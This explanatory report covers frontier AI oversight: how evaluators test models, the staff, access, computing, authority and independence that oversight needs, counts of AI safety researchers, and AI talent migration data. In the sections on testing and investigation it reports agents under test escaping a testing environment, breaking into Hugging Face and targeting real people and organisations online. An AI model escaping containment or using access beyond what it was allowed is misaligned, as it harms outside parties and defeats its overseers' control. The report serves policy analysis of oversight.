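# Where AI safety experts work, how they move, and whether governments can oversee frontier AI developers

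## What does it take to oversee a frontier AI developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

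A frontier model's behaviour comes from training, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits the data. Because developers don't write that behaviour line by line, even they have to find out by experiment what the finished model can do. They do this with evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before public release, and outsiders can do it only if the developer cooperates, voluntarily or because a law requires it.

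A public body's oversight capacity is its ability to learn what a developer's models do, judge the risk and act on it. Independence is the freedom to reach and publish findings without control by the company tested or by politicians with a stake in the result. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) add two practical conditions: evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and the arrangement has to last. For example, an evaluator may be free to publish its findings but depend on computing credits that will soon run out.

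### One model, from training to release

An overseer starts by deciding what to look for, before there is a model to test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, calls this risk modelling. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how an analyst takes a capability, such as skill at writing code, and traces the steps by which it could lead to real harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Without this analysis, it is hard to judge from a test score how dangerous a model is. Much of the detail is secret, which gives governments an advantage over private testers in risk modelling.

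Overseers need expertise in the field where the harm would occur. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for its chemical and biological team, lists synthetic biology, computational chemistry and biosecurity alongside machine learning and research engineering. Recruits must also pass the government's Developed Vetting, which requires them to have lived in Britain for five of the last ten years, so a biosecurity researcher who first moved to London last year would not yet be eligible.

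Tests should be ready before the model is, because developers leave little time between finishing a model and launching it. UK AISI therefore planned to write, review and approve its experiments, and draft the report, before getting access. The tests that need the fewest resources are sets of questions whose answers a second AI model marks against experts' rubrics. Agent tests give the model tools and a long task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find something hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try by hand to get dangerous help out of the model. Uplift studies compare people working with the model against people who have only existing tools such as web search. The institute planned to start with a few days of automated tests, then move on to one or two weeks of manual work, or several weeks of full red teaming, if the early results looked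 worrying.

This work takes engineers as well as scientists. UK AISI's *Cyber Security researcher*, another job notice, describes a team of security researchers, machine-learning researchers, research engineers and infrastructure engineers. The institute spent two years building the software its evaluations run on. It also needs people who can contain a test and watch it live, as UK AISI's *Incident Report* showed after agents under test in July 2026 targeted real people and organisations over the internet.

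The next skill is elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers reword their instructions, train the model further on the task, get round its safeguards, and wrap it in software (a "scaffold") that lets it browse, manage files and try again. UK AISI calls this "part science, part craft" and finds that methods often transfer poorly from one model to the next. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls it an "art" that requires auditors with experience of the newest models. Elicitation is probably the hardest skill to find outside the companies, because people learn it by working with such models every day. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that only "a handful of well-resourced organisations" can do rigorous outside evaluation, because others lack the expertise and computing power.

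In May the developer hands over its own safety evidence. This may be a safety case, which UK AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Reading it critically requires someone who has run similar experiments and knows where they go wrong. That person would check whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards off, how hard it tried to elicit dangerous abilities, and whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs.

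That last question matters because, by May, the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, but the risk also depends on how developers use and govern models internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluation company, has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded work itself, but the point about timing still holds.

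When something goes wrong, the overseer has to reconstruct what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, in which three people worked for six days on OpenAI's premises. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, by the estimate of METR (2026), the non-profit evaluator that employs two of them. The Decoder reports METR as saying that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. Investigators need both forensic and machine-learning skills, because they must read what agents did and then ask which part of their training taught them to do it.

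Writing and enforcing rules is the task most like ordinary government work, and it too can fail for lack of technical knowledge. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the Hugging Face break-in did not count as one because the definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The National Law Review explains that the law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A drafter who knew how developers test agents might have foreseen that a test could itself affect systems outside the test.

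Governments already have lawyers and inspectors, but they lack machine-learning engineers, cyber and biological specialists who can also work with AI, and people with long experience of large models. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), governments struggle to recruit technical specialists of any kind, and AI is one of the fields where competition for them is fiercest.

### The five ingredients of capacity

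Oversight capacity depends on staff, access, computing power, legal authority and independence. Money can buy only some of these, and a body that is strong in four can still fail because it lacks the fifth.

A regulator could have wide legal powers, a large computing budget, full access to every model and no ties to industry, and still miss a dangerous capability if its forty officials were all lawyers and generalists. Given a developer's model and a 300-page safety case, they might run a public benchmark on default settings, get a modest score and raise no objection. An experienced tester would have built a scaffold, allowed more attempts and found that the model could break into a hospital network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expresses doubt that most governments can build and keep such expertise at the scale and speed that frontier AI requires.

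Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access shows them all the internals and lets them retrain the model. Suppose the imaginary regulator has a first-rate team, but gets only black-box access to the finished model, four days before launch. If the model refuses every question about pathogens, the team cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, and has no time to find out. This is close to real practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Towards Publicly Accountable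 Frontier LLMs* (2023) had recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before release.

Computing power matters more than it did, because agents do better the longer they work. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, measured this work in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It measured ability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's work, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the best models on short cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. On one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. So an institute with skilled staff, legal powers and full access, but money for only 2 million tokens per task, could report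 in good faith that a model cannot carry out a long attack, when a criminal group with a bigger budget would find that it can. Newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so the error from a fixed budget can grow.

Even modest test programmes are expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one academic leaderboard's comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000.

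These technical resources can partly substitute for one another. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how deep each auditor's access to a target model went, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive in catching a developer that passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to one layer of internals gave most of the benefit in detecting lies by language models. The targets were thousands of tiny classifiers and four openly available language models, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to a frontier system. The result suggests that an overseer who is refused one resource should ask for another, although more computing power will not make up for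 a missing legal power.

Legal authority matters when a developer refuses to cooperate. An institute might have everything else it needs, and voluntary agreements with three developers. If a fourth declines to sign, trains a more dangerous model and uses it only in-house, the institute may never hear of it. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and raises the possibility that, without reporting duties, a developer could train and even release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Authority also matters after a test. Without it, an institute that finds a broken safeguard two days before launch can only ask the developer to wait.

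Independence is the least visible of the five, since a body without it can do excellent work that never reaches the public. For example, a well-staffed regulator with strong powers might find a serious flaw in a model in the same month that its minister announces a data centre the developer will build. The minister's office might then ask the regulator to hold its report until autumn, by which time the model could have millions of users.

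Companies can also put pressure on evaluators. Over 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which requires that evaluators keep full editorial control, that no frontier company own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on what they find. Adan and colleagues look at who controls the computing, funding and model access that an evaluation needs. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control those resources never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definition, which counts the ability to keep an evaluation going as part of independence. But an evaluator whose supplier can cut it off still has a reason to judge that supplier leniently.

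### Three kinds of overseeing body

Testing institutes, such as UK AISI, are state-backed technical bodies that evaluate models and advise government, usually without power over developers. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), frontier developers trust UK AISI to test models before release to a degree that no other independent body has matched. However, it has no basis in legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in its mandate within 15 months, both resulting from political rather than technical decisions. The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official description includes voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations but gives it no enforcement role.

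A regulator has the legal power to demand documents, set binding requirements and punish breaches. The leading example is the EU AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. But having these powers does not mean a regulator has the staff to use them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top mark for resources only to policies that guarantee long-term, ring-fenced funding, require high-level expertise, and include plans to recruit, train and retain staff.

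An outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, is a non-governmental body that tests models or audits developers it does not belong to. It can hire faster and pay more freely than a ministry, but it sees only what the developer agrees to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours leaving most audits to private bodies, partly so that no single institution holds all the power over AI oversight, and calls for public supervision to keep those audits from becoming "compliance theater". Different kinds of overseer can also work together. A regulator might order a test that an institute designs and an outside evaluator runs, as long as someone at the regulator can understand the result.

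The movement of researchers between countries and employers affects whom all three kinds of body can hire and whom their new staff depend on. A country that loses its machine-learning graduates to foreign companies has fewer candidates for its institute, and residence rules for security clearance exclude many of the people who arrive. An engineer who comes from a frontier developer may still own shares in it, depend on former colleagues there for their professional reputation, or expect to go back. Because so much of the experience with large models is inside the companies, the recruits who would add most to a public body's skill are often those with the closest ties to the firms it oversees.

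## How many AI safety researchers are there, and where do they work?

No one keeps a register of AI safety researchers, and the job requires no licence or standard degree. AI safety expertise is the ability to find, measure and reduce serious risks from advanced AI, including misuse and models acting against their developers' intentions. Many people have some of this ability but don't call themselves AI safety researchers, so any total depends on who is counted.

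The most detailed headcount, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one full-time post or two half-time ones. For 2022, McAleese had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Hilton (2023), writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reached the same total of about 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*

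### Building the count

McAleese searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, for organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, supplied more data. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent research, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of full-time-equivalent staff. Most staff at the large AI companies do other work, so for those companies McAleese relied on research agendas and publications. The company figures cover only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

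The technical list has 70 organisations with 629 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Three of these organisations, with 25 FTEs in total, had closed by 2025, which leaves 604 FTEs. The non-technical list has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, although the published table shows only 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

McAleese also fitted a curve to the technical data and got growth of 21 per cent a year. That figure is less reliable than the headcount, because the model assigns each organisation its 2025 staff for every year since it was founded. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. Inflating the early years makes growth look slower than it was. The two published estimates, 300 and then 600 three years later, imply growth of about 26 per cent a year, but some of that rise comes from finding more organisations the second time.

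### Employers and cities

The organisations in McAleese's tables can be grouped by type of employer, which McAleese did not do. On the technical side, Anthropic (40 FTEs), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) and Meta (5) have 90 in total. Eleven smaller firms, the largest of which is the interpretability company Goodfire, have another 73, for a company total of 163. Seventeen university groups have 136. Governments have 51, with 50 at UK AISI and one at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The remaining 254 work for non-profits such as METR. The middle column below shows the non-technical table grouped in the same way.

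| Employer | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 163 (27%) | 20 (4%) | 183 (17%) |
| Non-profits | 254 (42%) | 331 (68%) | 585 (54%) |
| Universities | 136 (23%) | 53 (11%) | 189 (17%) |
| Governments | 51 (8%) | 85 (17%) | 136 (12%) |
| Total | 604 | 489 | 1,093 |

Some organisations could be classified differently. Counting Apollo Research's 19 FTEs as company staff would raise the companies' share of technical staff to 30 per cent. The non-profit row also includes two government-backed Chinese bodies with 15 FTEs. The government row probably undercounts technical staff. McAleese listed the EU AI Office and the American testing centre (then called CAISI, now CAISSI) only as non-technical organisations, although the American centre runs evaluations.

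The table does not give locations, so the counts here use the headquarters of the larger organisations. The 23 active technical entries with at least 10 FTEs account for 439 of the 604 FTEs. Eleven of them, with 223 FTEs, are based in the San Francisco Bay Area: Anthropic, METR, Goodfire, MATS, Stanford's Center for AI Safety, the shared workspace Constellation, OpenAI, FAR, Transluce, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Redwood Research. Another five, with 119 FTEs, are based in London: UK AISI, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Conjecture and the London Initiative for AI Safety.

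At least 37 per cent of technical AI safety staff (223 of 604 full-time equivalents) work for organisations based in the Bay Area, and at least 20 per cent (119) work for organisations based in London. The other large groups are in Boston (22), Cambridge in England (15), and Madison, Montreal and Beijing (10 each), plus Apart Research (30), which works largely online. These figures count people by their organisation's headquarters, which may not be where they work. London-based Google DeepMind, for example, also has safety researchers in California. Even so, a government outside the United States and Britain would find few of these people already living in its country.

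### Testing the total

The main objection to the count is that it covers only people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI raised this in a comment and added that a lot of technical safety work in universities happens in groups that never use the term. McAleese agreed. A professor who studies how attackers extract private data from language models, or how to make a classifier resist tampered inputs, would probably not appear in the table, even though UK AISI recruits security researchers and machine-learning engineers with similar backgrounds.

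The same commenter said many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do call their work AI safety. The technical list has one Chinese entry, a research group at Peking University with 10 FTEs, or under 2 per cent of the total. The commenter's own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, but the table listed 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed.

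Another commenter noticed that McAleese keeps revising estimates for past years upwards. The 2022 count put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the 2025 count puts it above 100. The commenter reasoned that if the current figure is also too low, the true number may be 50 to 100 per cent higher, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. Part of the revision comes from giving organisations their present staff in every earlier year, which weakens this argument. But McAleese also attributed the revision to including more organisations, which suggests that more remain to be found.

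Some of the counts are also too high. The non-technical list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns risks from the most advanced AI, which would reduce the count to about six. Not everyone at a safety organisation does safety work. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative have 48 technical FTEs between them, but they exist largely to train or house other researchers. Correcting such overcounts might remove several dozen FTEs from the total, far fewer than the omissions could add.

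Headcounts are least certain at the frontier developers. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises Olson's (2026) column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and puts Olson's tally at about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is 3.4 per cent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 15 technical FTEs.

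Differences in definition probably explain much of this gap. Olson's tally does not define a safety role, and it may include people who moderate harmful content or write policy. If all 373 did belong in the technical count, they would replace the 85 FTEs that McAleese counted at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (xAI was not on the list), and the technical total would rise from 604 to 892. Companies would overtake non-profits as the largest sector, with their share rising from 27 to 51 per cent (451 of the 892). The non-profits' share would fall from 42 to 28 per cent and the governments' from 8 to 6.

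80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks. The charity thinks 1,100 is probably an undercount because it leaves out organisations without the safety label. Its own estimate also covers a wider category, since not all of these people focus on power-seeking AI. The charity gives no breakdown, so the estimate is an informed judgement.

There is still no reliable total for 2026. At 21 per cent growth, McAleese's 604 technical FTEs would have grown to about 730 by late 2026, but the growth rate is weakly supported and the starting figure is uncertain.

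### Who writes the papers

Publication records provide a way to check headcounts independently of team pages, but they miss people who test models or write internal reports and don't publish.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used lists of safety and ethics keywords to filter 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then had a language model check whether each remaining paper belonged. They found 9,634 safety-only authors, meaning those with no papers that matched an ethics keyword. Only 1,233 of them (13%) had written more than one of the selected papers.

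Another 2,328 repeat authors had both safety and ethics keywords across their papers. Some of them surely count as safety researchers, because people who write more papers are more likely to have one that matches an ethics keyword. The number of people who have published on safety more than once at these conferences is therefore between 1,233 and 3,561. That range fits 80,000 Hours' estimate of a "few thousand" better than McAleese's 604, although many of these authors work on safety part-time and some will have left the field since 2020.

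The number of safety papers has also grown much faster than the number of dedicated staff. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Silva defined safety fairly narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classed robustness work on narrower models separately. McAleese's technical headcount only doubled between 2022 and 2025, so most of the extra papers probably come from people outside the listed organisations. Some of the rise may also come from researchers describing familiar topics in newly fashionable terms.

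Silva classes work on discrimination and privacy as ethics, and criticises the safety field for treating such harms as outside its scope. A regulator with duties in those areas can draw on more experts than counts of safety researchers include.

Universities look much stronger in publications than in staff counts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares leading AI companies with leading universities, dividing credit for each paper according to its authors' employers, so a paper with three university authors and one company author counts as 0.75 for universities and 0.25 for companies. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities produced the equivalent of 438 papers on safety and reliability and the companies 255, which puts the universities' share at 63 per cent. The universities' share of generative AI research as a whole was 71 per cent, so the companies contribute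 relatively more to safety than to the rest of the subject. The companies' safety work is concentrated in testing and alignment, with little on policy or on what happens after release.

The widest survey by country is the Research Almanac from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). From 2019 to 2024, 21 per cent of English-language safety articles had an author at an American organisation and 12 per cent had one at a Chinese organisation. Germany had 5 per cent, and Britain and India had 4 per cent each. The American lead over China was larger among the most-cited articles, where the shares were 30 and 16 per cent. But Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period, while American output grew by 66 per cent.

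ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a deliberately very broad definition of safety and leaves out articles published only in Chinese. It relies on a machine-learning model to pick out the articles, and the model makes some mistakes. An earlier edition, covering 2018 to 2023, put the American share at 30 per cent. The new edition also uses improved data on authors' employers, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, so the fall to 21 per cent may partly reflect the change in data.

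Even with those caveats, the article counts differ greatly from McAleese's table. Chinese organisations contribute to 12 per cent of the articles but have under 2 per cent of the listed technical staff, which supports the complaint that the headcount misses Chinese groups. Britain has at least 22 per cent of the staff but contributes to only 4 per cent of the articles. The broad definition also under-represents some frontier developers. ETO's ten most prolific companies include IBM, Amazon and the German engineering firm Bosch, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so article counts would be a poor guide for a government trying to find people who know frontier models.

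### What holds under every method

Safety is a small part of AI by every measure. It makes up about 2 per cent of AI articles in ETO's broad survey, 6.4 per cent of papers at the conferences Silva studied, and 3.4 per cent of staff at four frontier developers in Olson's count. The safety field is also growing by every measure, though estimates of how fast vary enormously.

The United States ranks first in both dedicated staff and publications, followed by Britain in staff and China in publications. US organisations account for 255 of the 439 FTEs (58 per cent) at McAleese's larger technical entries, and they lead in both total and highly cited articles.

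Governments employ a small minority of technical safety staff. Even if McAleese missed half of them, making the real figure 102 rather than 51, and missed nobody in the other sectors, governments' share of the technical total would still be under 16 per cent. By contrast, the ranking of companies, universities and non-profits depends on the method used.

### Entering the field

Researchers now usually enter the field through fellowships. A typical fellowship pairs a newcomer with an experienced mentor for a research project lasting a few months. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that accept outsiders, charge no fees and often pay participants. Most of these programmes don't require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning.

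Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, but there are so many programmes now that, by one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete one this year. That is more than three times the number of technical researchers McAleese counted for 2025. Some fellowships are short or remote, and the same person may complete more than one, so the number of new full-time researchers will be far smaller.

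MATS has the best-known record of what participants do after a fellowship. It reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded a safety organisation. Apollo Research is one of the organisations that grew out of the programme. The 80 per cent figure is self-reported and does not show how many participants would have joined the field anyway. MATS is also prestigious enough that its graduates probably do better than most, and its early cohorts faced less competition because they looked for work before the current surge of fellows.

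Employers mostly complain about a shortage of experienced people. Hiring managers interviewed by MATS described a circular problem in which organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hire only juniors who can already work without much supervision. Research managers, who run other people's projects, are especially hard to find. Organisations' need for junior staff may fall further as AI systems take over routine research tasks. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short research jobs in AI safety.

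Much of this evidence comes from MATS and a few related organisations, and hiring for government and policy roles is less well documented. But recent changes in the programmes are consistent with this evidence. cleverhack's November 2026 additions include an Anthropic residency for established technical leaders and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. There is also a separate shortage of security skills. In one analysis of a leading job board, nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies required information-security skills.

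The surplus of juniors only partly helps a public testing body. It can expect plenty of applications from people who have completed one supervised project, and some of them will become excellent evaluators. But it also needs people who can design the tests, notice when a junior colleague has failed to draw out a model's full ability, and defend the result to the developer. Every other employer in the field is trying to hire those people too.

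## Are AI researchers still moving to the United States?

More than half of the technical safety staff at the larger organisations in McAleese's count work for American employers. American research has long depended on recruits from abroad. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface, reports that foreign workers make up 67 per cent of the top AI researchers at US institutions. Fewer may now be coming. The best-known recent figure is from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which reports that 89 per cent fewer AI researchers and developers were moving to the United States in 2025 than in 2017, and 80 per cent fewer than in 2024.

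More researchers still arrive in the United States than leave, according to the same report's data. The 89 per cent figure probably refers to the gap between arrivals and departures, which can shrink much faster than arrivals do. Part of the latest drop may also come from people who have moved but not yet updated their online profiles. There is still a real slowdown after allowing for both problems.

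### What fell by 89 per cent

The figures come from Zeki, a commercial data company that has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. Stanford HAI calls them "authors and inventors". Zeki builds a career timeline for each person from public web pages and purchased data. It assigns each person to the country where they worked that year, and counts a change of country as a move.

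Net flow to the United States, meaning arrivals minus departures, peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025, according to a chart of 21 countries in the AI Index chapter on research. A chart in a later chapter shows that both arrivals to and departures from the United States are falling.

The headline number of people "moving to the United States" most likely refers to net flow, although the phrase literally means arrivals and Stanford HAI does not specify. The claim appears among the highlights of the research chapter, which charts only net flow. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's own summary of the report, also puts the 89 and 80 per cent figures next to what appears to be the net-flow chart.

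If so, the 2025 figure of 26 implies a net flow of about 130 in 2024 and about 236 in 2017. Net flow would then have risen between 2017 and 2022, and the entire 89 per cent fall would have happened between 2022 and 2025.

Net flow can fall sharply while arrivals fall much less. In a made-up example, 500 researchers arrive in one year and 370 leave, for a net gain of 130. The next year 400 arrive and 374 leave, for a net gain of 26. Net flow has dropped by 80 per cent and arrivals by 20 per cent.

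### Moves that are missing from the latest year

People are often slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff or a career break. If someone's latest job has no end date, Zeki assumes that they still live in the same place. A researcher who moved from Toronto to Boston in August 2025 but hasn't updated their profile would still be counted in Toronto. The figures for the latest year will therefore miss more moves than those for earlier years. Zeki averages its figures over 12 months to smooth them, but this doesn't correct for unreported moves.

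The size of this effect is unknown. If half of the moves in 2025 were still missing, in both directions, the true net flow would be 52 rather than 26, and the fall from 2024 would be 60 per cent rather than 80. Recounting the 2025 moves with data collected a year or two later would show how large the effect is. Until then, the fall in both arrivals and departures is hard to interpret. Stanford HAI takes it as a sign that researchers increasingly stay within their own country or region, but late updates would also lower both counts.

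Late profile updates don't explain the earlier part of the decline well, because most people who moved in 2023 have updated their profiles by now. If the figures are read as net flows, the American figure had already fallen by about 60 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) describes a separate Zeki report on about 800,000 people in 115 countries, which found that arrivals in the United States now only matched departures. That report is weak confirmation because it comes from the same company, but it covers far more countries.

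### Comparing the flow with the stock

Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, about 42 per cent of the total for the 21 countries. Comparing the net flow with this stock requires knowing what period each flow figure covers. The appendix to the AI Index mentions a 12-month moving average without stating what it averages. However, every 2025 value in the net-flow chart is a whole number of twelfths. For example, 26.00 is 312 divided by 12, and Britain's 5.17 is 62 divided by 12. Dividing a year's total by 12 would produce this pattern, so the figures are almost certainly monthly averages.

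The United States therefore gained about 312 AI researchers from migration in 2025, or 0.14 per cent of its total. At that rate, migration would take seven years to increase the total by 1 per cent, and an equal net outflow would take just as long to reduce it by 1 per cent. Over that period, the number of Americans and resident foreigners who enter or leave the field will affect the total far more.

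The change looks more serious compared with the 2022 peak, when the net gain was about 3,900 people, or 1.8 per cent of the 2025 stock of AI researchers. If the annual gain stayed at its 2025 level for a decade, the United States would have about 36,000 fewer AI researchers than if the gain had stayed at its 2022 level, a difference equal to 16 per cent of the 2025 stock.

All of these figures probably miss foreign students who stay in the United States to work. Zeki locates people by their jobs, so a student whose first recorded job is in California may never count as having moved there. This is a large gap, since Interface reports that 67 per cent of people who earn AI-related master's degrees in the United States are non-residents.

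The other gap is that the data may leave out moves to or from countries outside the sample. The 21 national net flows for 2025 add up to a surplus of about four people, close to the zero expected if Zeki counted only moves among those 21 countries. In that case, a researcher who moved to Boston from Iran, Nigeria or China would not appear.

### How other countries compare

The table converts Zeki's monthly averages for 2025 into yearly totals. The last column shows a different measure, from LinkedIn, published in the AI Index's economy chapter. It has two values for most countries because the chapter's two charts give different figures.

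| Country | Stock (Zeki) | Net flow, monthly average (Zeki) | Net flow over the year | Net flow as share of stock | Net AI migration per 10,000 LinkedIn members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 26.00 | +312 | +0.14% | 1.22 or 0.92 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.92 | −203 | −0.40% | −1.28 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.42 | −29 | −0.06% | 0.17 or 1.09 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 5.17 | +62 | +0.18% | 1.04 or 0.62 |
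| Canada | 31,450 | −7.08 | −85 | −0.27% | 1.23 or 0.07 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 0.25 | +3 | +0.03% | 1.72 or 2.45 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.58 | −31 | −0.47% | 1.36 or 0.90 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | 3.08 | +37 | +1.08% | 1.77 or 2.02 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | 2.58 | +31 | +1.00% | 4.40 or 6.52 |

In Zeki's data, the United States still has the largest net gain of AI researchers. Relative to the number they already had, Britain gained slightly more than the United States, and the two Gulf states gained the most, although they started with very few. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, at about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, but neither gained many from migration in 2025. Canada attracted many researchers around 2020 but now loses more than it gains.

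India had the largest net loss. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) concluded that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. Net flow cannot show that, because another country could have more departures but enough arrivals to offset them. India's net losses are also much smaller than they used to be. They once roughly mirrored American net gains, because the United States was the main destination for Indian researchers. Stanford HAI now describes India as turning from a net exporter into a net absorber, although India's 2025 net flow is still negative.

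Most of these flows are tiny, so small differences between countries in a single year don't mean much. Switzerland's gain was about three people, and one research group moving from Zurich to London could have turned it into a loss.

### LinkedIn and BCG

LinkedIn counts members as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job. Many software engineers and data scientists meet that test without having published any research. LinkedIn counts a member as having moved when they change the location on their profile. It reports each country's net flow of AI talent per 10,000 LinkedIn members of all occupations there, so small countries with many foreign professionals can score highly. Luxembourg ranks first, with a net gain of 5.23.

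LinkedIn's rankings are not robust, since Canada is far ahead of Germany in one of the AI Index charts and far behind it in the other. The figure for the United States is 1.22 in one chart, 0.92 in the other and 1.07 in an example in the appendix. The charts agree more on whether a country is gaining or losing AI workers than on how many. Both show gains for the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf states.

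LinkedIn's figures also suggest a much larger American gain than Zeki's. In the appendix, people with AI engineering skills make up 0.88 per cent of American members, or 88 in every 10,000. A net gain of 0.92 to 1.22 per 10,000 members therefore equals 1.0 to 1.4 per cent of the American AI workforce, at least seven times Zeki's 0.14 per cent. LinkedIn covers a broader range of jobs and counts arrivals from every country, which probably explains much of the difference.

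The consultancy BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) takes a third approach, tracking 221 million people with at least a bachelor's degree. Cross-border moves by AI workers fell by 12 per cent in 2025, to 315,000, and moves by people with PhDs fell by 19 per cent, to 164,000. The United States received about a quarter of each group. Its share of PhD holders rose, but according to a BCG press release (2026), its share of AI workers fell slightly. Arrivals in the United States must therefore have fallen by somewhat more than 12 per cent among AI workers, and by less than 19 per cent among PhD holders.

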